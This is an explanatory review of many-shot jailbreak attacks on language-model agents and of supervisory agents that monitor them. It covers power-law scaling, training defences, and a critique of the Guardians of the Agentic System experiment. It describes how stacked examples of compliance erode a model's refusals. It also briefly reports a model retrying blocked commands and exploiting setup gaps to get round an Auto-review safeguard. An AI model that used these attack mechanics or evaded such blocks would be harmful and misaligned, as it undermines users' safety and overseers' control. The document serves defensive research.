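# Supervisory Agents as a Defence Against Many-Shot Jailbreaks in Agentic Systems

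## Many-shot jailbreaks, agents and supervisors

A many-shot jailbreak is an attack that tries to make a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The attacker fills the model's input with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with such requests, then adds a real request at the end. If the attack works, the model continues the pattern and answers. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that it worked on the leading models of the time. One defence is a supervisory agent, a second model that monitors what the first one receives and does. This defence matters most when the first model is itself an agent that can send mail or run code as well as write text.

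### How examples steer a model

A model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, including the user's question, earlier messages and any pasted documents. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's plain-language account of the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the typical window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with windows from 128,000 tokens (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 2 million (Grok 4 Fast). The attack needs a long window because its prompts are long. Anil and colleagues built attack strings of nearly 70,000 tokens, which far exceed the typical window of early 2023 but take up only 3.5% of Grok 4 Fast's.

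In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a model given five English words with their French translations, then a sixth English word, supplies the French without being told to translate. Each example question with its answer is called a "shot", which is where many-shot jailbreaking gets its name.

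Suppose a prompt contains two hundred short exchanges in which a customer asks something ordinary, such as when the library opens, and the assistant replies with an insult. If the prompt ends with a new question about boiling an egg, a model that would normally answer politely is now more likely to reply with another insult. Anil and colleagues ran almost the same test on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, and it replied with insults almost every time. A many-shot jailbreak has the same structure, but its example exchanges, or "shots", show an assistant complying with harmful requests. On the harmful tasks they tested, five shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. Between those numbers, the effect grew according to a power law.

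### When the target is an agent

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The software around the model gives it a task, and the model writes a tool call, such as a request to search a mailbox. The software executes the call and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next call. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The worker agent is the agent that does the user's task, and the attack targets it.

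In a chat, a successful jailbreak produces text, which a person still has to act on. In an agent, the model may continue the pattern with a tool call, which the software carries out, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. Anil and colleagues measured text replies, so the claim that many-shot examples would carry over to actions is an inference. It is a small one, because a tool call is also text that the model generates from its context.

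Agents also take in far more text than a chat does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a coding agent that can work over millions of tokens in a single task, moving across several context windows by a process called compaction. Some agents also keep a memory of notes from one session, which the software loads into the next. Much of what the worker agent reads is therefore text that its user never wrote or saw.

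Context length alone can change how often an agent refuses harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues took tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless multi-step jobs with simulated tools, and padded the context with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the starting rate according to its main text. Random padding contains no examples of compliance, so these results are about long contexts and not about many-shot attacks. A small share of the refusals came after the agent had begun the task. Late refusals matter more for an agent than in a chat, because the agent may already have made several tool calls.

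### Three forms that are often confused

In the original form of the attack, Anil and colleagues sent the model one long prompt containing both sides of an invented dialogue. They noted that this plain version needs access through an API, the interface by which programs call a model. Consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a made-up conversation history. For an agent, this limits the attackers to people who control the model's input, such as a customer building on the API.

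A multi-turn jailbreak is a real conversation in which the attacker sends successive messages, the model replies to each, and the attacker adjusts. The attacker has to obtain every compliant answer in the context from the model itself, so the attack cannot start with 256 of them. Despite the similar name, *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) studies a different attack from many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker breaks the model once and then asks it different harmful questions in later turns. The paper also claims to be the first study of multi-turn jailbreaking, but a year earlier Li, Han and colleagues had reported, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that failed less than 10% of the time under automated single-message attacks.

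A model's resistance to single-prompt attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to attacks spread over a conversation. The security vendor Cisco tested 15 models against both. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.19% of single-turn attacks and 11.16% of multi-turn ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. These are a vendor's own tests and don't directly measure resistance to many-shot prompts, but the direction of the gap varies between models, which is a reason not to use the success rate of one form of attack to estimate that of another.

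Examples can also reach an agent through the material it works with, such as web pages, shared documents, stored memories and tool results. The attacker then needs no access to the model's interface. The closest attack with published measurements is indirect prompt injection, in which third-party content contains instructions meant to redirect the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. The injections in the published tests are instructions, whereas a document holding two hundred worked examples of bad behaviour might contain no instructions at all. The claim that such a document would work on an agent is an inference from what Anil and colleagues found with prompts.

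This difference determines what a defender has to monitor. A check on the user's prompt can cover an entire invented dialogue before the worker agent starts, but it covers only the opening of a real conversation and misses any document the agent fetches later.

### The supervisory agent

A supervisory agent, also called a guardian agent, is a separate model that monitors a worker agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can intervene. Depending on the design, it may read only the incoming prompt, only the worker agent's proposed tool call, only the final output, or the transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. Many supervisors rely partly on a guardrail model, which is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

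Supervisors also differ in when they run. A blocking check must finish before the worker agent can continue. Other supervisors run alongside the worker or review the transcript afterwards. These don't keep the user waiting, but they may report an action only after the worker has taken it.

A supervisor may allow a step, block it, rewrite the text, or alert a person. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a protocol called Auto-review has a second model judge certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment it normally works in. If the second model finds a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the worker agent not to try anything similar. For internal use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead monitors full trajectories, including the model's written reasoning, and the monitor pages staff who can stop the work. There is a precedent for rewriting: in 2024, Anthropic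 responded to the many-shot attack by classifying and modifying prompts before the model received them.

Safety training changes the worker agent's own weights so that it refuses harmful requests. A many-shot jailbreak weakens that tendency by putting its examples in the context of the model that has to refuse. Anthropic found that training a model to refuse many-shot prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. A supervisor can help because it has its own context and instructions, and it can receive the suspicious text as material to judge instead of a conversation to continue. It can still fail, because it is usually a language model too and has to read the same text.

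In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as layers of one approach, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it treats model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. These layers still depend on each other. When OpenAI tested how models react to an Auto-review denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt. The test involved no attacker. A block is more reliable when the worker agent accepts it, which a jailbroken agent may not do.

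### Three error rates

Take an invented test in which a supervisor reads 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks.

| | Supervisor flags | Supervisor lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the supervisor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result, and the table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. If flagged inputs go no further and the worker agent refuses 6 of the 10 attacks that get through, then 4 attempts in 100 succeed, a rate of 4%. A system whose supervisor has mediocre recall can have a lower attack success rate than one with a good supervisor if its worker agent is better at refusing attacks.

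Published figures can mislead because real traffic contains far fewer attacks than a test set. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, the same supervisor would catch 90 attacks but raise about 20,000 false alarms. Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries. On a different set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The attacks differ, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference, but either figure alone would give the wrong impression.

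### What developers publish about current models

The detailed many-shot measurements date from 2024 and cover models such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. The two most relevant documents on current models give no comparable figures. The robustness section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports results for a fixed set of adversarial prompts, attackers that adapt over several turns, and prompt injection. The fixed set may include many-shot prompts, but OpenAI describes it by subject (biology, violence, cybersecurity), not by technique. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no heading for many-shot attacks in its contents, and its sections on harmful requests and safeguard robustness give no results for them. Those sections do report a harmless response rate of 96.34% on single harmful requests through the API, as well as results for simulated conversations.

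Most of these figures also come from tests of the model alone. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production, and Anthropic did the same for its harmful-request tests. Anthropic's cyber robustness test did include safeguards. An automated attacker had 400 calls against the safeguarded model, could see when the safeguards blocked it, and could rewind to an earlier point and try again. Anthropic reports a very low attack success rate. This result is more useful to a defender, though again the attack was not specifically many-shot.

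Independent testers measure jailbreaks in general. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker for four models. It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* pools single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Its November 2026 reports put the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

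It is reasonable to guess from this evidence that the plain attack of 2024 does much worse against the best current models, but two findings make this uncertain. Adversa AI, a security vendor, tested a related attack that hides a request in a pattern-completion task with only a few examples. It never succeeded on GPT-5 but succeeded 60% of the time on the newer GPT-5.4. This is a vendor's result on a different technique, but that technique also exploits in-context learning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Resistance can fall between versions, so developers who build an agent on a new model cannot assume that the model is as robust as its predecessor.

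## Why more examples make the attack stronger

Anil and colleagues found a power law that relates the number of shots in a prompt to the probability of a harmful answer. It explains why 256 shots are more effective than five, and why training a model to refuse a single harmful request gives weaker protection against hundreds of examples.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues started from a set of ready-made harmful answers and calculated how probable the model made each one after n shots. This measure picks up changes that a count of successful attacks would miss, because a probability can rise a thousandfold and still be too small to show up in a sample. They then took the negative logarithm of each probability, which turns small probabilities into large numbers. A probability of 1 gives 0, one half gives about 0.69, and 0.00005 gives about 10, so the attacker wants a low value. The average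 over many questions followed this formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer after n shots)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the expected negative log-probability, and n is the number of shots. C sets the starting value. When K is zero, C is the value after one shot, and a high C means the model is very unlikely to comply at first. The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the value falls as the attacker adds examples. K is a floor that the value approaches as the prompt gets longer. If K were 3, the probability could never rise above about 5%.

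The table below uses invented values, with K at zero. Each cell gives the result of the formula, then the matching probability in brackets.

| Shots | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (0.00005) | 20 (0.000000002) | 10 (0.00005) |
| 16 | 2.5 (0.08) | 5 (0.007) | 5 (0.007) |
| 256 | 0.625 (0.54) | 1.25 (0.29) | 2.5 (0.08) |
| 1,024 | 0.31 (0.73) | 0.625 (0.54) | 1.77 (0.17) |

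In the first column, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 1 in 20,000 at one shot to 0.54 at 256 shots. The second column shows a model with twice the C. It looks far safer at one shot, but the attacker can still reach 0.54 with 1,024 shots. Halving α instead helps the defender much more, because the attacker would then need 65,536 shots to reach the same probability. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

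These probabilities make most sense for one-word answers. A long answer could be worded in many ways, so the probability of any exact wording stays tiny even when the attack works. The formula describes how the odds change with n.

When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's height and α its steepness, so papers on the subject call them the intercept and the slope.

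### How well the pattern holds

The results for 5 and 256 shots came from Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues also tested five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) on yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and found that about 128 shots were enough for the attack to work on all of them. On requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts they tried.

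Within the Claude 2.0 family, models with more parameters had a larger α, so an attacker needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success. Developers generally want models to learn quickly from examples, but this ability also helps attackers.

The formula also describes harmless tasks. On six question-answering datasets covering trivia, logic and common sense, the probability of the right answer improved with the number of examples along the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, a developer can't simply train the mechanism away, because useful tasks depend on it too. For example, a company that shows a model fifty labelled invoices and asks it to label the next one needs α to be large enough for the model to learn from those examples.

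### Why training raises C and leaves alpha alone

Developers mainly train models to refuse harmful requests through supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during both kinds of training. C rose, so a harmful answer to a request with no examples became less likely, but α did not fall.

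They then trained against the attack itself, fine-tuning a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots and testing it on prompts of up to 30. Again, C rose and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result.

Anil and colleagues concede that a high enough C could still protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker would run out of room for examples. But they also found that combining the examples with another jailbreak technique lowers C, which reverses some of the increase from training. This protection is even less reliable for agents with context windows of a million tokens or more.

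*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation for why α is hard to change. It treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian updating. On this view, a model's predictions are a weighted mix of several kinds of text it could be continuing, and each example moves weight towards the kinds that make that example probable. Suppose training has left a weight of one in a million on "an assistant that complies with harmful requests", and each shot is twice as probable from that assistant as from one that refuses. Twenty shots multiply the odds by about a million, which makes the two about equally likely. If further training cuts the starting weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs 30 shots, only ten more than before.

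Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after its safety and instruction training. The training lowered the starting weight on harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. In small models they trained from scratch on artificial data, light fine-tuning also changed mainly the starting weights. The larger of these models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour stopped coming back.

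The Bayesian formula differs from the power law, and the evidence does not clearly favour either. On the artificial data, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest of a curve better from its first 5% (an error of 0.049 against 0.062), but it fitted whole curves no better. Under both formulas, ordinary safety training mostly changes where the attacker starts, which is the point that matters for defence.

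Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe the examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. They recorded the internal activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for one fixed harmful question. With one example before the question, its activations were close to those of other harmful prompts, which the models refuse. As the number of examples rose to 16, the activations gradually moved into the region of harmless prompts. The paper argues mathematically that, to a first approximation, training on the same examples would produce a matching shift.

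If examples act like training, recent ones might have more influence, and a second experiment in the paper fits that idea. Chen and colleagues added one example of a refusal to many-shot prompts that otherwise succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 63.5% of the time. The refusal lowered the success rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the context, but to 4.2% when placed after the final question.

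### Training that claims to flatten the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can reduce the slope after all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, a mix of ordinary exchanges and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer. They combined this with input sanitisation, which strips out the special markers that identify the speaker to the model. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, and half of the training attacks contained invented markers.

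The slopes below are for attacks with invented markers. A negative slope means that more examples help the attacker. The last two columns show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, found the model's reply acceptable after a full-length attack with the normal markers. A full-length attack had 28 shots on the third set and 48 on the others.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Acceptable before | Acceptable after |
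|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 4% | 100% |

The second and third sets of questions were not used in training, so the effect extended to new material. The model also kept its ability to learn from examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle solvable only by inferring the rule from the prompt, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. The one visible drawback was in long harmless conversations, where two judge models chose the original model's replies by more than two to one.

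Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data. Their training attacks also ranged from 8 to 65 shots, while Anil and colleagues stopped at ten. The extra length may have mattered as much.

On the first set of questions, the slope shrank but did not disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on these questions at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran the same model at up to 128,000 tokens, so the projection could have been tested directly. Until someone repeats Ackerman and Panickssery's work on longer prompts and larger models, it shows only that the slope can change in one small model over a few dozen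 shots.

Other training defences help less and have larger side effects. Chen and colleagues compared their method with MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model on safe behaviour over several turns. Against many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA cut the success rate from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. The average score on ordinary tasks fell from 33.9 to 31.3 with MTSA and 32.1 with MUSE. On one test, MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9% to 28%. These figures come from a paper that promotes a rival defence. The paper also labels them as 32-shot results, but its test of different prompt lengths gives the 63.5% figure at 64 shots.

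Some later models resist the attack better without any added defence. In the same paper, attacks with 256 shots succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. The success rate still rose with the number of shots for both models.

### Harmful examples or sheer length?

Kim and colleagues attribute the attack's success more to the length of the context than to the examples in it. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 50 clearly harmful questions and filled the context with different kinds of material. When they filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, the success rate followed context length more closely than the number of examples. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could weaken refusals. As the context grew, the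 success rate peaked early, fell, then rose again close to the 128,000-token limit.

These results need a large qualification because, in their main experiments, Kim and colleagues also told the model that its restrictions no longer applied. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models largely resisted, and attacks became more successful mainly near the limit of the context window. The main experiments therefore show how length affects a model already under another kind of attack, rather than the effect of many-shot jailbreaking alone.

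Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested how the content of the examples affects compliance. They kept the total number of examples fixed, at up to 128, and varied how many were harmful. Each prompt contained only the examples and a final harmful question. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, which would not happen if every example of a helpful assistant had the same effect. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, mostly refused whatever the mix.

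They then added harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones constant. This made the context longer, but Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B complied less often. The Llama-3.1-8B result contradicts what Kim and colleagues found with the same model. The extra instruction is the most likely reason, and context length may be another. Dai and Patel cut each example to 2,000 characters, so 128 examples come to roughly 64,000 tokens at most, well below the lengths at which Kim and colleagues saw the final rise.

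On balance, harmful examples have their own effect at moderate context lengths, and very long contexts can weaken refusals whatever they contain. The padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, which used agents and no examples, also suggest this effect of length for some models.

Kim and colleagues also raise a fair objection to using the power law as a measure of danger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-probability of harmful answers fell steadily as they added shots, but the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. This is consistent with the power law, since a probability can rise a great deal and still be negligible. A defender therefore needs to measure both the log-probability and the success rate.

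### What a supervisor can change

All of these many-shot experiments scored text answers and none tested a supervisory agent, so any conclusion about one is an inference. Training is meant to change C and α in the model under attack, whereas a supervisor can control how many examples reach the worker agent without changing either value.

Removing some of the examples isn't enough. In the first column of the worked example, a supervisor that deletes 192 of 256 shots lowers the probability of a harmful answer only from 0.54 to 0.29. Lowering it to 0.08 would require deleting 240. The power law that makes the attacker's early examples so effective also makes the last few that remain effective, which favours blocking the whole prompt once the supervisor has recognised the pattern. A third option, which Anil and colleagues found promising, is to add warning text to the prompt.

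A supervisor that looks only for harmful examples would miss the harmless padding that Kim and colleagues used. It would do better to also judge the final request on its own. A request for help with a weapon is the same sentence after 256 examples as after none, and the examples cannot influence a supervisor that reads only that sentence. This works less well when the request depends on what came before, as in "now do the same for the next one".

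When the supervisor has to read the examples, how its instructions present them may matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a related effect, in which a few narrow examples of bad answers make a model misbehave much more widely. Susceptible models did this when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but presenting harmful content as evidence to consult was not enough to cause it. This supports giving a supervisor the suspicious text as material to judge, although *LongGuard* (2026) documents weaknesses in guardrail models in long contexts.

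## A three-agent experiment against many-shot jailbreaks

In *Guardians of the Agentic System*, Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested a supervisory agent against what they call many-shot jailbreaking. The idea behind the experiment is sound, but their attack differs from the one Anil and colleagues described, and the published figures don't show how much the supervisor helped.

### The three agents

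The experiment is a simulation with three language-model agents, each with its own instructions and tools. RocketAI is the attacker, with tools for brainstorming and elaborating ideas. Star-LordAI is the worker agent and the target, with tools for proposing projects and giving instructions. Barua and colleagues describe it as a susceptible agent that will often give dangerous answers unless something stops it.

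GrootAI, the supervisory agent, has five tools for detecting harmful content, blocking a response, generating a safe response, logging an event and sending an alert. These cover most of what a supervisor might do with text, but none of them stops a tool call by Star-LordAI before it runs.

### The order of events

The paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 3:

1. The program picks a number of shots, N, and generates the attack prompts.
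2. Star-LordAI receives the prompts one at a time and answers each. The software executes any tool calls it makes and adds the results to its history.
3. After the last prompt, GrootAI goes through Star-LordAI's messages one by one and can use its own tools.
4. The program searches GrootAI's messages for the phrase "Harmful response blocked". If the phrase appears anywhere, the run counts as a success for the defence. If not, it counts as a failure.

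GrootAI therefore starts only when Star-LordAI has finished. Barua and colleagues write that GrootAI intercepts harmful content before it reaches the user. That is possible for text, because a program can hold an answer back until the check is complete, but not for actions. If Star-LordAI could send real mail, the mail would have gone out in step 2. The guardian in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, runs on every turn instead.

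The test in step 4 is also a poor measure of success. A run counts as a success if Star-LordAI gives 50 harmful answers and GrootAI blocks only one of them, or if GrootAI blocks a harmless answer by mistake. Yet the run counts as a failure if Star-LordAI refuses all 50 requests and GrootAI rightly does nothing.

RocketAI never takes a turn in the algorithm. Its prompts exist before the conversation starts, so it can't change its approach when Star-LordAI refuses, even though the paper describes an adversary that works iteratively.

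### Successive turns instead of one long prompt

Barua and colleagues define the attack as a series of prompts and responses in which the attacker wants the last response to be harmful. Anil and colleagues instead put the whole dialogue in a single prompt, with invented replies. In Algorithm 3, Star-LordAI writes its own replies, which makes the attack a multi-turn jailbreak, though one with a fixed script.

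An attacker who has to wait for real replies may receive refusals, which could strengthen the target's resistance, as a late refusal did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The pattern also builds up while the worker agent is answering, so a supervisor can't read all of it in advance. A good result on one form would only be indirect evidence about the other.

### The risk formula

Barua and colleagues define the total risk T, which the defence should make as small as possible:

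T = E[P(harmful | R) × (1 − P(detect | P, R, D))]

P on its own stands for the prompts, R for the responses and D for the defence's actions. E means the average over all conversations. The first factor is the probability that a response is harmful, and the second is the probability that the supervisor misses it. If 80% of responses are harmful and GrootAI detects 90% of those, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. A developer could halve it by making the worker agent comply half as often or by raising detection from 90% to 95%.

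The formula has no term for false alarms. A supervisor that flags everything has a detection probability of 1 and a risk of zero, but the worker agent under it can't do any work. This happens in practice. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 jailbreak defences on a common agent. Two of them, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, blocked every plain harmful request but also rejected all 250 harmless ones.

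The formula also counts a detected response as harmless, which is true only if the supervisor acts in time. Barua and colleagues report no value of T for any model, so the formula describes only a goal.

### What the results measure

The experiments used five models, all now well behind the best systems. The attack success rate was 0.685 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.722 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.755 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.781 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.801 for DeepSeek R1 7B. It rose with the length of the jailbreak prompt on every model. The power law would predict an increase, but Barua and colleagues measured length in characters and give no results by number of shots.

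The paper also reports a form of unsafe recall, the share of harmful outputs from successful jailbreaks that each model correctly identified. It ranged from 85% for DeepSeek R1 7B to 95% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper doesn't specify whether the attack success rates include GrootAI's blocking, and it reports no comparison of runs with and without GrootAI. If the rates describe Star-LordAI on its own, and the detection rates describe GrootAI running on the same model, then the supervisor works well, leaving a risk of about 4% for Llama (0.755 × 0.05) and 12% for DeepSeek (0.801 × 0.15). If the attack success rates already include GrootAI's blocking, the attack on Llama still succeeded 75.5% of the time with the supervisor switched on. The first reading seems more likely, because the detection rates refer to jailbreaks that had already succeeded.

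The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Barua and colleagues report three measures of how varied the attack prompts were, and these differ between models. For example, the share of unique word sequences was 92% for Gemini and 85% for Llama. If these figures describe the prompts, as the paper states, the models did not all face the same prompts, and Gemini's lower jailbreak rate could reflect easier attacks. The paper found no clear link between prompt variety and attack success, but five models are too few to rule one out.

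Barua and colleagues also do not explain how their categories of reply relate to the attack success rate. They sorted replies into partial rejection, partial obedience and full obedience. They single out Gemma and DeepSeek for a dangerously high number of fully obedient replies, yet Gemma has the second-lowest attack success rate. Both can be true if partial obedience also counts as a success.

### The 94% figure

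The abstract gives 94% accuracy for Gemini 1.5 Pro as an example of strong detection, but that figure comes from a different experiment, which involves neither GrootAI nor many-shot prompts. In this experiment, which Barua and colleagues call a Reverse Turing Test, an agent named GamoraAI guards a simulated network. It records normal behaviour, scans for systems that deviate from it, sends them diagnostic questions and can quarantine a server or stop a process. The accuracy figure is supposed to measure how well GamoraAI tells rogue systems from harmless ones, but the results section describes the table containing it as a measure of how well each model produces human-like text.

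The table also fails a simple arithmetic check. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right:

accuracy = (share of rogue systems × recall) + (share of harmless systems × (1 − false alarm rate))

The two shares add up to 1, so accuracy is a weighted average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate. Accuracy therefore has to lie between those two values, whatever the mix of systems in the test.

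| Model | Recall | 1 − false alarm rate | Possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 96% | 96–97% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.5% | 95% | 95–96.5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 94% | 94–96% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 94% | 93% | 93–94% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93% | 92% | 92–93% | 87% |

All five reported values are 2 to 5 points too low, which is more than rounding can explain. The error makes the detector look worse than the other columns imply, so it doesn't suggest that anyone inflated the result. There may be an innocent cause, such as accuracy figures from a different set of trials, but the paper doesn't mention one. Until someone explains the mismatch, neither the 94% nor the recall beside it is safe to quote.

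The paper's remaining experiment has similar problems. An agent called ObserverAI watches a group of agents for members that only pretend to share the group's goals. It caught 85% of stealthy pretenders but only 70% of overt ones, the reverse of what one would expect. It also has a 98% detection rate in a scenario called "No Faking", where there should be nothing to detect. Here too, the results section describes a different task, detecting AI-written text.

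### Does a longer attack help or hurt?

Barua and colleagues report in their results that longer prompts made the attack more successful on all models. They write in their discussion that the overall probability of a harmful response falls as the attacker presents more prompts. They add that a limited number of prompts could overwhelm the system, and that GrootAI eventually detected and mitigated the attacks, though prolonged attacks still exposed weaknesses.

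These statements could be compatible. One long prompt differs from many short ones, and a supervisor might become more suspicious as a conversation goes on even while the worker agent becomes easier to steer. If so, that would be an important finding, because an attacker who added examples would also make the attack easier to catch. But testing this requires the rates of harmful answers and of detection at each number of prompts, and the paper reports neither.

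The paper also doesn't measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that Star-LordAI still completes under GrootAI's supervision. It does show how each model sorted harmless and harmful texts, and it reports errors in both directions, but sorting texts is a different task from running an agent.

### The authors' own limits, and their case for supervision

Barua and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is artificial, that their prompts leave out more complex attacks, and that a single defending agent can't test a defence with several layers. They also note that all their models had already had safety training, and say that these models mostly behaved safely even under intense attack. This claim is hard to reconcile with attack success rates of 68.5% and above. The instructions that made Star-LordAI susceptible may explain the difference, in which case the rates reflect Star-LordAI's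 set-up more than the models.

Their argument for active supervision doesn't depend on these numbers. They point out that most safety tests give one model one prompt and score one answer, while real agents hold long conversations, use tools and work with other agents. A supervisor that follows the interaction can act on things that checking a single answer would miss. Separate roles also make failures easier to trace, since a tester can see whether the worker agent complied, the supervisor missed the attack, or the block came too late. GrootAI can also alert an administrator, so the system doesn't rely on a model's judgement alone.

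Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) provide better evidence for this argument in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They built five multi-agent systems, for jobs such as travel planning and writing code, and made one agent in each a saboteur that tried to persuade the others to take harmful actions. They then ran the same attacks with a guardian agent that reads the messages between agents and ends the session if it detects sabotage. The attack success rate fell on all four models tested. In relative terms, it fell by 63% for Mistral and 27% for GPT-4.1, where it went from about 76% to about 55%, so most attacks on GPT-4.1 still worked. In sessions without an attacker, a judge model scored the quality of the agents' plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without, a difference that was not significant.

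This study shows that a supervisor with no special training can reduce harmful actions without an obvious loss of quality, and it includes the comparison that the GrootAI experiment lacks. However, the attack was a rogue agent, not a many-shot prompt, so the results don't show that a guardian would catch a prompt containing 256 examples of compliance.

### Reviews and later work

*Guardians of the Agentic System* has no reviews on Sciety, a site that gathers public reviews of preprints, and there appears to be no replication or direct follow-up. The similarly named *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tests a different system, AutoDefense, on a wider range of jailbreaks.

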